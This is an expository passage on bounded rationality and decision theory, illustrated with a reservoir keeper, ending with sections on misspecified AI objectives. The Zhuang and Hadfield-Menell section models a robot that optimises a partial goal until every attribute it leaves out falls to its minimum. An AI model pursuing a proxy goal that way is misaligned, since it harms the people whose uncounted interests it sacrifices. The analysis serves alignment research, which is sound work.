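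Suppose the keeper expects a payoff of 5 from opening the gate halfway. He hasn't worked out the payoff from keeping it shut, but he thinks it is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If he does the calculation, he will keep the gate shut if the answer is 6 and open it halfway if the answer is 2. His expected payoff is then 5.5, which is 0.5 more than if he opens the gate without calculating. He should calculate if the lake's rise in the meantime lowers his payoff by 0.3, but open the gate now if it lowers his payoff by 0.6.

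Liu's (1999) *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, which summarizes part of the book, lists two cases in which an agent shouldn't compute: when the delay would do more harm than the computation would do good, and when the computation can't change what the agent does. If the keeper's calculation could only give 3.5 or 4.5, he would open the gate halfway whatever the result, so he shouldn't spend even a minute on it.

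The second case is harder to recognise when calculations work together. Suppose two calculations bear on the payoff from keeping the gate shut, and each will move his estimate of 4 up or down by 0.75. Neither alone can raise the estimate above 5, so an agent that rates calculations one at a time will do neither. But one time in four both will raise it, and keeping the gate shut will be worth 5.5. An agent can avoid this mistake by rating calculations in combination, but there are soon too many combinations to rate.

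The value of computation resembles the value of information, but the keeper's calculation tells him nothing that his model didn't already imply. An example from the philosopher Ian Hacking (1967), which Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, retells, shows why this matters. An agent has to bet on which of two products is larger, where each product is of two five-digit binary numbers. Take 10110 × 11011 and 11000 × 11001. Suppose the agent thinks the second is 60 per cent likely to be larger, and a correct bet pays 1. Multiplying would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 1, so the work is worth doing if it costs less than 0.4. (The second is larger, by 600 to 594.)

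Standard decision theory does not allow that 60 per cent. The answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an agent whose probabilities obey the theory must already be certain of it and would gain nothing by multiplying. Tash points out that the theory's account of what information to seek assumes the agent has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. To put a value on its own calculations, an agent therefore has to hold probabilities that are incoherent by the theory's standard.

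### Doesn't deciding how long to think also take thought?

The keeper had to estimate the calculation's possible results, its effect on his choice and the harm from delay to find that it was worth 0.5. Making this estimate also took time while the lake was rising. He might have asked first whether the estimate was worth making, and before that, whether that question was worth asking. He could never start if he had to justify each piece of thinking with another.

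Hacking replied that the calculations get smaller at each level until the agent can safely ignore them. If each level takes a tenth of the work of the level below it, the infinite series adds only a ninth to the work of the original calculation. This answers the worry about time, but Tash objects that it doesn't show that the higher levels will decide well. In Hacking's example, the procedure for deciding whether to multiply is harder to specify than either multiplying or guessing, and it is only one of many procedures the agent could use, which differ in what they ignore. Choosing the right one is harder still, and that choice belongs to the next level up. Tash similarly objects to satisficing that somebody has to choose the aspiration level and the set of options to search, which may be no easier than solving the original problem.

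Another reply is that thinking rests on habits that the agent doesn't stop to justify. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes an agent that can control its reasoning in two ways. It can choose directly what to think about and for how long, or it can choose "laws of thought" that then operate automatically. The agent's makeup gives it a minimum of rationality that takes no time or attention, and any deliberation adds to that minimum. The keeper might decide during a quiet winter never to spend more than ten minutes thinking about the gate. On a stormy night he follows this rule without reconsidering the limit.

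The keeper's winter decision suggests a different way of judging a limited agent. In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality*, a standard that applies to the agent's program as a whole:

best program = the program, among all those the agent's machine can run, that has the highest expected payoff in the agent's environment

A bounded-optimal program performs at least as well overall as any other program that fits on the machine. Overall performance includes the effects of every delay, so the program gets no credit for reaching a good answer too late. It may still make individual decisions that look foolish. It also doesn't need to reason about its own reasoning, which helps only if it improves decisions enough to make up for the time it takes.

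Suppose that a full calculation always takes 0.5 from the keeper's payoff and adds 2 to it on three nights in ten. If he calculates every night, he gains an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.1 a night over acting on his first guess. If a quick check that takes 0.2 from his payoff tells him which nights need the calculation, he gains 0.3 × (2 − 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.25. If the check takes 0.4, he gains only 0.05, and would do better to calculate every night without checking.

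Tash accepts this change of view but argues that the difficulty remains, because a designer must now do the work. Finding the best program for speed chess may be as hard as finding the best moves. Russell and Subramanian also offered a looser standard, though even that may be hard to meet. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

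The regress is less of a problem for the designer, however, who can spend all winter choosing a program that has to act within seconds. Tash thinks only an outsider can judge whether the designer used that time well, by treating the designer as another agent. He concludes that neither an agent nor its designer can fully judge its own rationality. The keeper can be his own designer in the winter, but he will then rely on assumptions he isn't examining. Bounded optimality therefore gives him a standard for comparing habits he has already thought of, but much less help in finding new ones.

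### Saving thought by keeping to a plan

An agent can limit its reasoning by making a habit of not reconsidering what it has already decided. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, give plans a major role in limiting how much more reasoning an agent has to do. They keep the older view that reasoning produces plans, and add that plans determine what the agent will reason about next.

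Suppose the keeper decides on Monday to have the lake low by Friday so that a mason can repair the wall. The plan is partial, since he hasn't yet decided when to open the gate or how far. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency*, such a plan settles a question about the future, poses the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible solutions. The keeper now has to find a way to lower the lake without flooding the village, and he can ignore any schedule that leaves it high on Friday.

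The filter also applies to new opportunities. If the sailing club asks for a full lake on Thursday, the keeper refuses without working out what the regatta would be worth. But a filter without exceptions would be dangerous, so the agent also needs an *override*, a condition under which it considers an option that conflicts with its plan. A drought warning, for example, might make the keeper reconsider emptying the lake.

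If the override responds too easily, he will keep reconsidering the repair only to decide that Monday's plan was right after all. He will turn down offers he would have accepted on reflection if it responds too rarely. The override must also be quick to apply, because the filter would save him no effort if he had to work out the full value of the regatta to see whether it was worth considering.

Programmers have built many systems, known as *belief-desire-intention agents*, on this idea. The beliefs are the agent's picture of its situation. The desires are states of affairs it would like to bring about, which may conflict, and the intentions are the desires it has committed to. In each cycle, the program lists the options that recent events have opened up, adds some of them to its intentions, carries out a step, takes in new events, and drops any intention that it has achieved or that has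 become impossible. Most of these systems draw on a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance instead of working out their own. This is quick, but an agent that doesn't look ahead can start on a plan that it can't undo or that uses up something it will need later.

### How stubborn should an agent be?

Computer scientists have tested commitment to plans in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by carrying tiles to holes. The holes appear and disappear while it works, so an agent that thinks for too long may find its hole gone. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Which did better depended on how fast the world changed. In the usual summary of their results, bold agents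 do better when it changes slowly, because cautious ones waste time reconsidering, and cautious agents do better when it changes fast, because they notice sooner that a plan has become pointless.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. The original gave agents only one kind of goal, so they had very little to think about and the benefits of thinking were hard to study. In the new version, agents also had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The table compares the scores of the most and least committed agents at six of the rates. The *t*-statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by its estimated error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely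 to arise by chance.

| Rate of change | *t*-statistic in favour of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The committed agent did better at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the rate increased, then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. Filtering saves more as the world speeds up, but the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it filters out matters more. At the highest speed, both agents failed at nearly everything.

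These results don't show cautious agents overtaking bold ones, although the usual account of Kinny and Georgeff would lead one to expect it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Pollack used a different filter and a different world. Her most committed agent still reconsidered occasionally, so the result doesn't favour never reconsidering. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement. Both experiments support the more modest claim that the right amount of commitment depends on how quickly the world changes and how long thinking takes. Somebody has to measure or guess that amount, because an agent can't determine it from its plans.

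### How far ahead do people look?

Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, studied how far ahead people plan, whereas the experiments on construals tested which obstacles people keep in mind. Each maze had an exit hidden in one of several rooms, and people had to reach it in as few steps as possible. They could see inside a room only when it came into their line of sight, and the exit was equally likely to be under any of the hidden squares.

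A perfect planner would work out the expected number of steps for every order in which it could search the rooms. The researchers represented a planner with a limited horizon by shrinking everything after the next room by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

cost of a room = steps to see into it + p × (steps from there to the exit) + γ × (1 − p) × cost of the best next room

where p is the probability that the exit is in the room. With γ = 1 the planner looks all the way ahead, and with γ = 0 it considers only the next room. One can think of γ as the chance that the planner goes on thinking after each room, so a planner with γ = 0.5 considers two rooms ahead on average.

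Suppose a small room two steps to the left has a fifth of the hidden squares, and a large room four steps to the right has the rest. If the exit is in a room, it is one step away once that room is open. Walking from one room to the other takes six steps. If a planner weights the steps it would take after failing to find the exit in the first room by γ, it estimates 2.2 + 5.6γ steps for going left first and 4.8 + 1.4γ for going right first. A perfect planner (γ = 1) goes right, which takes 6.2 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for going left. A planner with γ below about 0.62 goes left, because it gives too little weight to the long walk back.

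In the first experiment, 116 people searched 40 mazes and chose closer rooms more often than a perfect planner would. Their first moves in each maze had a correlation of 0.49 with the predictions of perfect planning, and 0.81 with those of the best limited-horizon model, which also allowed for errors in judging the number of squares. In one maze, two rooms were equally far away and had equally many squares, but one was long and the other compact. Perfect planning and simple rules based on distance or size predict no preference between them. The limited-horizon model predicts that people will open the compact room first, because doing so puts off the longer walk, and about 70 per cent did.

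Most of those mazes had only two rooms, so the experiment barely distinguished planning from simple rules such as "go to the nearest room". In the second experiment, 100 people searched 23 larger mazes, designed so that the first choices looked identical to anyone considering only the next room. The planning models did much better than the simple rules in these mazes, which is good evidence that people look beyond the next step.

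The evidence that people stop short of planning to the end is less clear. The planner that correlated best with people's choices in the second experiment did not include γ. It looked all the way ahead but misjudged probabilities. Kryven and colleagues still favour a limited horizon, partly because of how long people took to decide. In the second experiment, a rise in γ from 0 to 1 was associated with about half a second more thought before the first move and 0.13 seconds less before each later one. People who seemed to plan further ahead therefore did more of their thinking at the start. The researchers don't name a single winning model, and they think different people may use different strategies.

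Studies of other tasks, which Kryven and colleagues review, also suggest that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead. In the Tower of London, a puzzle about stacking disks in a certain order, people make more unnecessary moves when the solution requires more planning. In chess and a game called Four in a Row, experts plan further ahead than beginners, so the limit can change with practice. In other experiments, people could pay to uncover the rewards along a route before choosing it. They weighed the cost of looking against what they might gain, roughly as an agent using the value of computation would.

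If people weighed their thinking in the same way, higher stakes should make them look further ahead. Kryven and colleagues haven't tested this in these mazes, but they doubt it, because another study found that money does little to improve performance on tasks that require learning. If they're right, how far ahead people plan in the mazes depends more on ability or habit than on a new estimate of the value of thinking further.

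## How can an agent act sensibly when some consequences have not occurred to it?

If the reservoir keeper's model leaves out silt, he will never foresee the reservoir filling with mud, however many steps ahead he plans. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave decision theory its best-known axioms in 1954, thought that this limited where his theory applied, and he explained the limit with two proverbs. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a *small world* as one where an agent can always look before it leaps, and a large world as one where there are some bridges it can't cross until it comes to them. The simplified problem that an agent solves is a small world standing in for a larger one.

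Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, traces this to Savage's view that people arrive at probabilities by starting with snap judgements, asking what they would believe after each thing they might learn, and revising until their judgements are consistent. When Savage found that his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent, he changed them. But an agent can only check its beliefs against discoveries it can list beforehand. Isaac Newton couldn't have asked himself how he would respond to learning that speeds close to that of light don't combine by simple addition.

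### When more detail changes the answer

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes somebody who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Suppose the picnic is 80 per cent likely to be by the water, and that a swim by the water or a game of tennis inland is worth 10, while having the wrong equipment is worth 0. On average the suit is worth 8 and the racket 2. If he treats owning each one as the final outcome, he will keep these values even after he hears where the picnic is:

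small world, picnic inland: suit 8, racket 2, so buy the suit

larger world, picnic inland: suit 0, racket 10, so buy the racket

Savage treated buying a swimsuit as an act and a refreshing swim with friends as one of its possible consequences. But a swim, like a swimsuit, may be better or worse depending on something its description leaves out, so the agent avoids this problem only if it describes everything that affects the consequence's value. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that Savage later connected his discussion of small worlds with this difficulty. His theory requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state of the world, which is hard to ensure if consequences are described coarsely.

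*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) says that Savage avoided the problem of overlooked consequences by imagining an ideal agent that has already taken everything into account implicitly, so that spelling out more detail can't change its choice. The paper instead accepts that more detail can change the choice, and proposes that the agent enlarge its model over time. A critic could then find two bets, one the agent would accept before thinking further and one it would accept afterwards, that together are certain to lose money. The paper argues that this does no harm, because no agent that had committed to the first bet would go on to take the second.

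Joyce (2009), in *Decision Problems*, calls Savage's book the classic treatment of how to describe a decision, and one that most economists still endorse. As *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) recounts, Joyce criticised David Lewis's version of causal decision theory because it doesn't apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face. Lewis's agent weighs hypotheses that settle everything it cares about, and no real agent has a list of those. A theory for small worlds should instead give an act the same value at any level of detail. One way to achieve this is to value each coarse outcome at the average of its finer versions:

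U(outcome) = Σ P(detail | act, state, outcome) × U(outcome with that detail)

This gives the suit a value of 0 for an inland picnic straight away, because the buyer has some idea of what people do at inland picnics. But the keeper who has never thought of the village downstream can't include it in any average. When he can't see the rain, he expects 4.6 from opening the gate, while the expected value in the larger world, which includes the village, is 0.1. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, therefore ask under what conditions an agent whose awareness is still growing has a good enough picture for the decision at hand.

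### Why isn't unawareness just a very low probability?

If the keeper thinks there is one chance in a thousand that silt is filling the lake, he can multiply that chance by the harm, decide whether a survey is worth paying for, and bet on the result. A keeper who is unaware of silt can do none of this. His unawareness also differs from giving silt a probability of zero, which would mean he was certain there was no silt, when he has no opinion about that either. Someone unaware of a statement is also unaware of its denial, whereas lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

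In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published a theorem that seemed to show that the usual models of knowledge have no room for unawareness at all. A *standard state-space model* contains a list of states, and ordinary logic holds in each. What the agent knows or is aware of depends only on which states make a statement true, so two statements that are true in the same states count as one. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, restate the theorem's conditions on unawareness. Applied to silt, they are:

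- If the keeper is unaware of silt, he doesn't know that there is silt, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- He never knows that he is unaware of silt.
- If he is unaware of silt, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If he also knows whatever is true in every state, he must be aware of everything. If he were unaware of silt, he would also be unaware of that unawareness, and so would not know that he doesn't know he is unaware of silt. But there is no state in which he knows he is unaware of silt. "He doesn't know that he is unaware of silt" is therefore true in every state, so he does know it, which is a contradiction. Weakening his logical powers helps little. Even if we assume only that he knows the parts of any conjunction he knows, he must be aware of everything if he knows anything.

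Fritz and Lederman object that the proof applies the conditions in every state of the model. Some states describe situations the modeller wants to make predictions about, while others only represent what the agent can't rule out. To represent the keeper as not knowing that he doesn't know he is unaware, the model needs a state in which he does know he is unaware. That state breaks one of the conditions, but the modeller never claims that it describes a real keeper. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the states of the first kind and the agent is still unaware of something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini have little ground to object, because their own solution uses extra states in which ordinary logic fails. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) proposes another definition of knowledge, meant to leave room for unawareness in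 a standard model.

Fritz and Lederman then prove a stronger result, which needs its assumptions only in the real states. Suppose that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both parts, and that anyone aware of a denial is aware of what it denies. The keeper is aware that the lake is high. In the model, this is the same claim as "the lake is high, and silt is building up or it isn't", because the two are true in exactly the same states. He is therefore aware of the second part, which is true in every state. That part is also the denial of a claim that is true in no state, so he is aware of that claim too. Adding "and silt is building up" to that claim still gives one that is true in no state, so the model treats the two as the same, and he is aware of silt.

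They avoid this conclusion by denying that awareness of a conjunction always extends to its parts. "Aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it, and they argue that the assumption fails for two of these meanings. Their example of inattention is the police inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story who has every concept needed to notice that a dog did nothing in the night, but doesn't notice until Holmes mentions it. The keeper may be unaware of silt in the same way. He knows that streams carry mud but has never connected this with the mark on the wall.

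### Players who miss some of the moves

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already avoided the problem in another way in 1988, by giving the agent a separate list of the sentences it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if the sentence is on the list and is true in every state the agent considers possible. "The lake is high" can be on the list without the longer sentence about silt, even though both are true in the same states. The list can contain almost anything, so a modeller has to add conditions to make it realistic. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, report that several later models of unawareness are, in a precise sense, special cases of this method.

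A list of sentences doesn't determine what an agent will do. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, but Halpern and Rêgo study what players do in games when they may be unaware of some of the moves. Their main example can be told about the keeper and a farmer. The keeper can hold back some spare water, which is worth 1 to each of them, or release it. If he releases it, the farmer can put it on his fields, which is worth 0 to the keeper and 2 to the farmer, or store it in an old quarry and share it in August, which is worth 2 to the keeper and 3 to the farmer. It is a Nash equilibrium for the keeper to release the water and the farmer to store it. But a keeper who has never thought of the quarry expects to get 0 from releasing the water, so he holds it back.

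Halpern and Rêgo represent this with several game trees. The modeller's tree contains every move, while the others contain only what some player is aware of. Each point where a player moves is linked to the tree that the player believes in at that point, much as agents in the networks of influence diagrams described earlier use different blocks. Suppose the keeper knows about the quarry but thinks that the farmer is unaware of it with probability p. If an aware farmer would use the quarry, releasing the water is worth 2(1 − p) to the keeper, so he releases it only if p is below a half. If p is above a half, they both lose the benefit of the quarry, even if the farmer knows about it too.

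In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each player has a separate strategy for every tree they might come to believe in, and each strategy is a best response within its tree. The strategies are separate because a player can't plan for the discovery of a move that hasn't occurred to them. Every such game has an equilibrium of this kind, but it may also have poor ones. In one, the keeper holds the water back whatever p is, because he expects the farmer to use it on the fields. The farmer loses nothing by planning this, since he never receives any water. Foxabbott and colleagues criticised Nash equilibrium for much the same reason.

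Halpern and Rêgo also cover players who suspect that they are missing something. Such a player adds a *virtual move* to the tree, which stands for "something I haven't thought of", and guesses the payoffs that follow. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the farmer has some better use for the water and will choose it, and guesses that his own payoff would then be 2. Releasing the water is then worth 1.2 to him, so he releases it without ever having heard of the quarry. Chess programs do something similar when they stop calculating at a certain depth and estimate the value of the position they have reached. Players can also add virtual moves for themselves, which gives them a reason to delay a decision in case a better option turns up.

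### What happens to old beliefs when something new turns up?

Suppose the keeper thinks that the lake will end the summer full with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4. He then hears that algae can make a lake's water undrinkable, which had never occurred to him. Bayes's rule can't tell him what to believe now, because it works by ruling out possibilities that were on the list already. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that he should keep the old odds:

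new P(full) ÷ new P(low) = old P(full) ÷ old P(low)

If he gives algae a probability of 0.2, he divides the other 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, giving 0.48 to full and 0.32 to low. If he later rules algae out, Bayes's rule takes him back to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name. The requirement follows from the assumption that if two acts have the same results wherever the discovery makes a difference, the discovery shouldn't change which one he prefers.

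Karni and Vierø treat a state as a full account of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are 3² = 9 states, and the odds between the original four stay the same. If it instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two depending on what the new act would do. The agent should keep the odds between the old states the same, counting the probability of each as the sum of its two parts. An agent can also discover a connection that it had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes breeding there carried yellow fever.

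The theory leaves the 0.2 for algae open. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. This is fair, but a Bayesian agent has to choose probabilities without guidance from the theory only once, while their agent has to do so after every discovery.

Keeping the old odds, as reverse Bayesianism requires, can also be wrong. Suppose the lake is falling too fast, and the keeper suspects either a leak in the dam or farmers taking too much water. At first he gives a leak a probability of 0.25. Then he finds a damp patch below the dam, which he would expect with probability 0.9 if there were a leak and 0.2 if there weren't, so he raises the probability of a leak to 0.6. A neighbour now mentions springs, which had never occurred to him. He judges there is an even chance of a spring under the patch, which would make the ground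 damp whether or not the dam leaks. The patch then has a probability of 0.95 with a leak and 0.6 without one, so the probability of a leak should fall to about 0.35 rather than stay at 0.6.

A defender of the rule can answer that the neighbour gave him both a new idea and a reason to reconsider his evidence, and that only the new idea should leave the odds unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two formally by letting an agent extend its old probabilities to a finer description of the world and then condition on something it couldn't have described before. When there is nothing to condition on, this reduces to reverse Bayesianism. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) likewise deny that an agent must always keep its old odds, because being told about something can inform the agent as well as widen its awareness. The rule is therefore safest when the discovery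 has no bearing on the old possibilities, but the agent has to judge whether it does.

### Leaving room for "something else"

The keeper could have prepared for algae by giving some probability to a *catch-all*, the possibility that none of the things he has thought of will happen. He might start with 0.48 for full, 0.32 for low and 0.2 for something else. When he hears of algae, he moves 0.15 of that 0.2 to algae and leaves 0.05 for anything else he hasn't thought of. His probabilities for full and low stay the same.

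The usual objection is that he has no basis for the 0.2. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes several philosophers who raise it. Some would leave out the catch-all and calculate only with the possibilities the agent is aware of, while others would give it an indefinite probability or none. De Canson defends the catch-all. Her example is somebody who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. On the standard interpretation, the full set of possibilities represents what is necessarily true, and that doesn't grow when somebody thinks of something new. Short stories were therefore always in the set, and the person who learns about them gains the ability to tell them apart from the rest. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* also argues that an agent can have attitudes of a sort, in the form of dispositions,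 towards things it is unaware of.

An agent can sometimes use past experience to estimate the chance of meeting something new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly finds new kinds of object, and identifies which preferences correspond to keeping its old odds after each discovery. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. Warren Ewens's 1972 formula gives this chance as θ/(n + θ) after n observations, where θ measures how varied the source is. If the keeper has recorded 40 faults at the dam and θ is 2, the chance that the next fault is of a new kind is 2/42, or about 5 per cent.

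This estimates how often surprises happen but not how much harm they do. Opening the gate when he can't see the rain beats shutting it by 3.6 in the keeper's original model. With a probability c for something else, the advantage of opening becomes

(1 − c) × 3.6 + c × d

where d is how much better opening would be than shutting if something else happened. If d is zero, the catch-all makes no difference to his choice, however large it is. If c is 0.2, he should shut the gate only if d is below −14.4. He can't work d out from a consequence he hasn't thought of, though he may have some evidence about it. If most of the past surprises at the dam came after somebody opened the gate, d is probably negative.

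### Keeping options open

An agent can often tell whether it could stop or reverse an action without knowing why it might want to. Suppose the keeper can cut a permanent channel through the bank, worth 5 if nothing unexpected happens, or hire pumps, worth 4. A bad surprise would take 11 off the value of the channel but only 1 off the value of the pumps, because he could send them back. If the chance of such a surprise is u, the channel is worth 5 − 11u on average and the pumps 4 − u, so he should hire the pumps if u is above a tenth. He still has to guess u and the size of the harm, but he doesn't need to know what the surprise would be.

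This advice has limits. Waiting is itself an action, and it can have consequences that nobody foresaw, such as a storm during the month the keeper was keeping his options open. Flexibility can also be a weakness when other agents can predict an agent's decisions. *Open minded updatelessness* uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her decision perfectly and chooses the best response, so the opponent swerves if she is sure to drive straight on. Alice therefore benefits from committing in advance, but she may do so before some important possibility has occurred to her. *Open minded updatelessness* argues that agents should be able to revisit their commitments if they discover new principles for setting their initial probabilities. The keeper's plan to empty the lake by Friday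 needed an override for a similar reason, though he could only list warnings he had already thought of.

### Guarding against the worst model

An agent can keep a set of probability models, rather than just one, and choose the act whose worst expected result across the set is best. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard axioms in 1989. According to Karni and Vierø, Kochov connected the rule with unawareness by showing that an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete has beliefs in the form of a set of probabilities, which it revises as the picture becomes more precise.

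Suppose the keeper can't see the rain and knows only that the chance of heavy rain is between 0.1 and 0.3. He calculates that shutting the gate is worth at least 1 and opening it at least 4.2, so of the two settings he should choose to open it. But he doesn't know about the village, and if the chance of heavy rain is really 0.3, opening the gate is worth 0.1, far below his supposed minimum. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) points out that models of this type still start from a list of states like Savage's. They allow for doubt about how likely the listed states are, but they don't protect against what the list omits. Adding more frightening models doesn't help either, because a set that includes a disaster for every act makes all the acts look equally bad.

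*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, also uses worst cases, but it changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn assume that one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent smaller than its world may not have a true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else unspecified. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions that have that regularity, so it can include the true world even though the agent could never fully describe that world.

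For example, the keeper might believe that rain is always light after a red sunset, and have no idea what determines how heavy it is on other nights. After a red sunset he shuts the gate and gets 10. On other nights, shutting it could give him −20, while opening it gives him at least 4, so he chooses opening over shutting. These guarantees hold however complicated the weather is, and he doesn't have to think of the mechanisms behind it. Under suitable conditions, an agent with several such hypotheses can learn to do about as well in the long run as any true one guarantees.

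The guarantee of 4 still depends on the keeper's table of payoffs. If opening the gate in heavy rain floods a village he has never thought of, he gets −9 on those nights. He could allow for this by adopting a weaker hypothesis that also doesn't specify how the gate affects the valley. But if it allows the same unlimited harm from opening the gate as from shutting it, both settings have the same worst case, and he has no reason to prefer one over the other. To use the theory to choose, he has to assume that at least some of his actions can't do certain kinds of harm.

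## What happens to the things that the agent's goals leave out?

A keeper who foresees every consequence of opening the gate can still do harm if his goal variables cover only part of what matters. The town may care about things that nobody told him to count, or he may realize on reflection that he cares about more than his goals include. More accurate rules would not help in either case, because they would only make him better at getting what he counts.

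Suppose he has ten units of water to divide between the town and the river. If the town gets x and the river gets y, the true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. An even split is worth √5 + √5 = 4.47. If he counts only x, he gives the town everything, which is worth √10 = 3.16, the lowest possible value.

The harm may take time to appear. Suppose he starts in a year when the town gets only one unit of water, and gradually moves more water to the town.

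| Town | River | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Pursuing a goal that ignores the river increases value until the split is even. Value then falls slowly at first, but the last unit reduces it by more than the previous four combined. Anyone who judged the goal by its early results would have thought it was good.

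### When does a partial goal end in a loss?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens in general. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot is given a goal that includes only some of them. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, and the robot changes the world gradually until it can't achieve any more of its goal.

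If the robot reaches a stable state, every attribute its goal leaves out ends at its minimum, because if the river still had some water, the robot could raise its score by moving a little of it to the town. This isn't always bad. If the true value were 2x + y, giving the town all the water would be the best choice.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can grow without limit. For any level of true value, however low, the possible states of the world that reach it must form a *compact* set. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising any partial goal ends below that level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, the robot can pursue some partial goal to the limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable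 level. The keeper's loss stops at 3.16 because the river can't get any lower than empty. If he were neglecting the town's savings instead, the loss could grow without limit, because savings can turn into ever larger debts.

Whether the condition holds depends largely on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = extra value from a little more of an attribute ÷ extra resources it uses

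The result holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, if values and resource use add up across attributes, and if an extra unit always uses at least some minimum of resources. The sensitivity of the town's water at x units is 1/(2√x), which falls from 0.5 at one unit to 0.16 at ten.

Sensitivity can also fall because resources run short. In one example, a website recommends content, and its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. An extra unit of revenue always adds the same value, but it uses up more and more of the users' attention. The best outcome is 5 of each attribute, a total of 20. If the website maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with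 7.07 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the website counted.

### How much would a safe goal have to say?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a person's preferences a fixed goal must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it is clearly worse than what an agent that knew nothing would bring about. Such an agent does little good, but it also lacks the skill to do much harm. Their lower bound is

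information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to pick out enough safe ones for the agent to find one it can reach. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as arbitrary goals become less likely to do well by chance.

The bound may be large or small. Suppose safety requires an average value of 0.5, the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then 2.3 bits, and the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think that describing a single safe outcome for a programming agent might take terabytes, which would make the full goal too long to specify. That estimate requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare, which they might be if an outcome is a whole history of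 the world and nearly all such histories are noise.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to infer the value of any other. People's preferences do allow such inferences, since somebody who dislikes one flood will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the total stays high if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. But the extension still assumes that one group's value can't be inferred from another's, so it probably overstates how much a designer has to specify.

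### What if nothing competes, or the agent doesn't try very hard?

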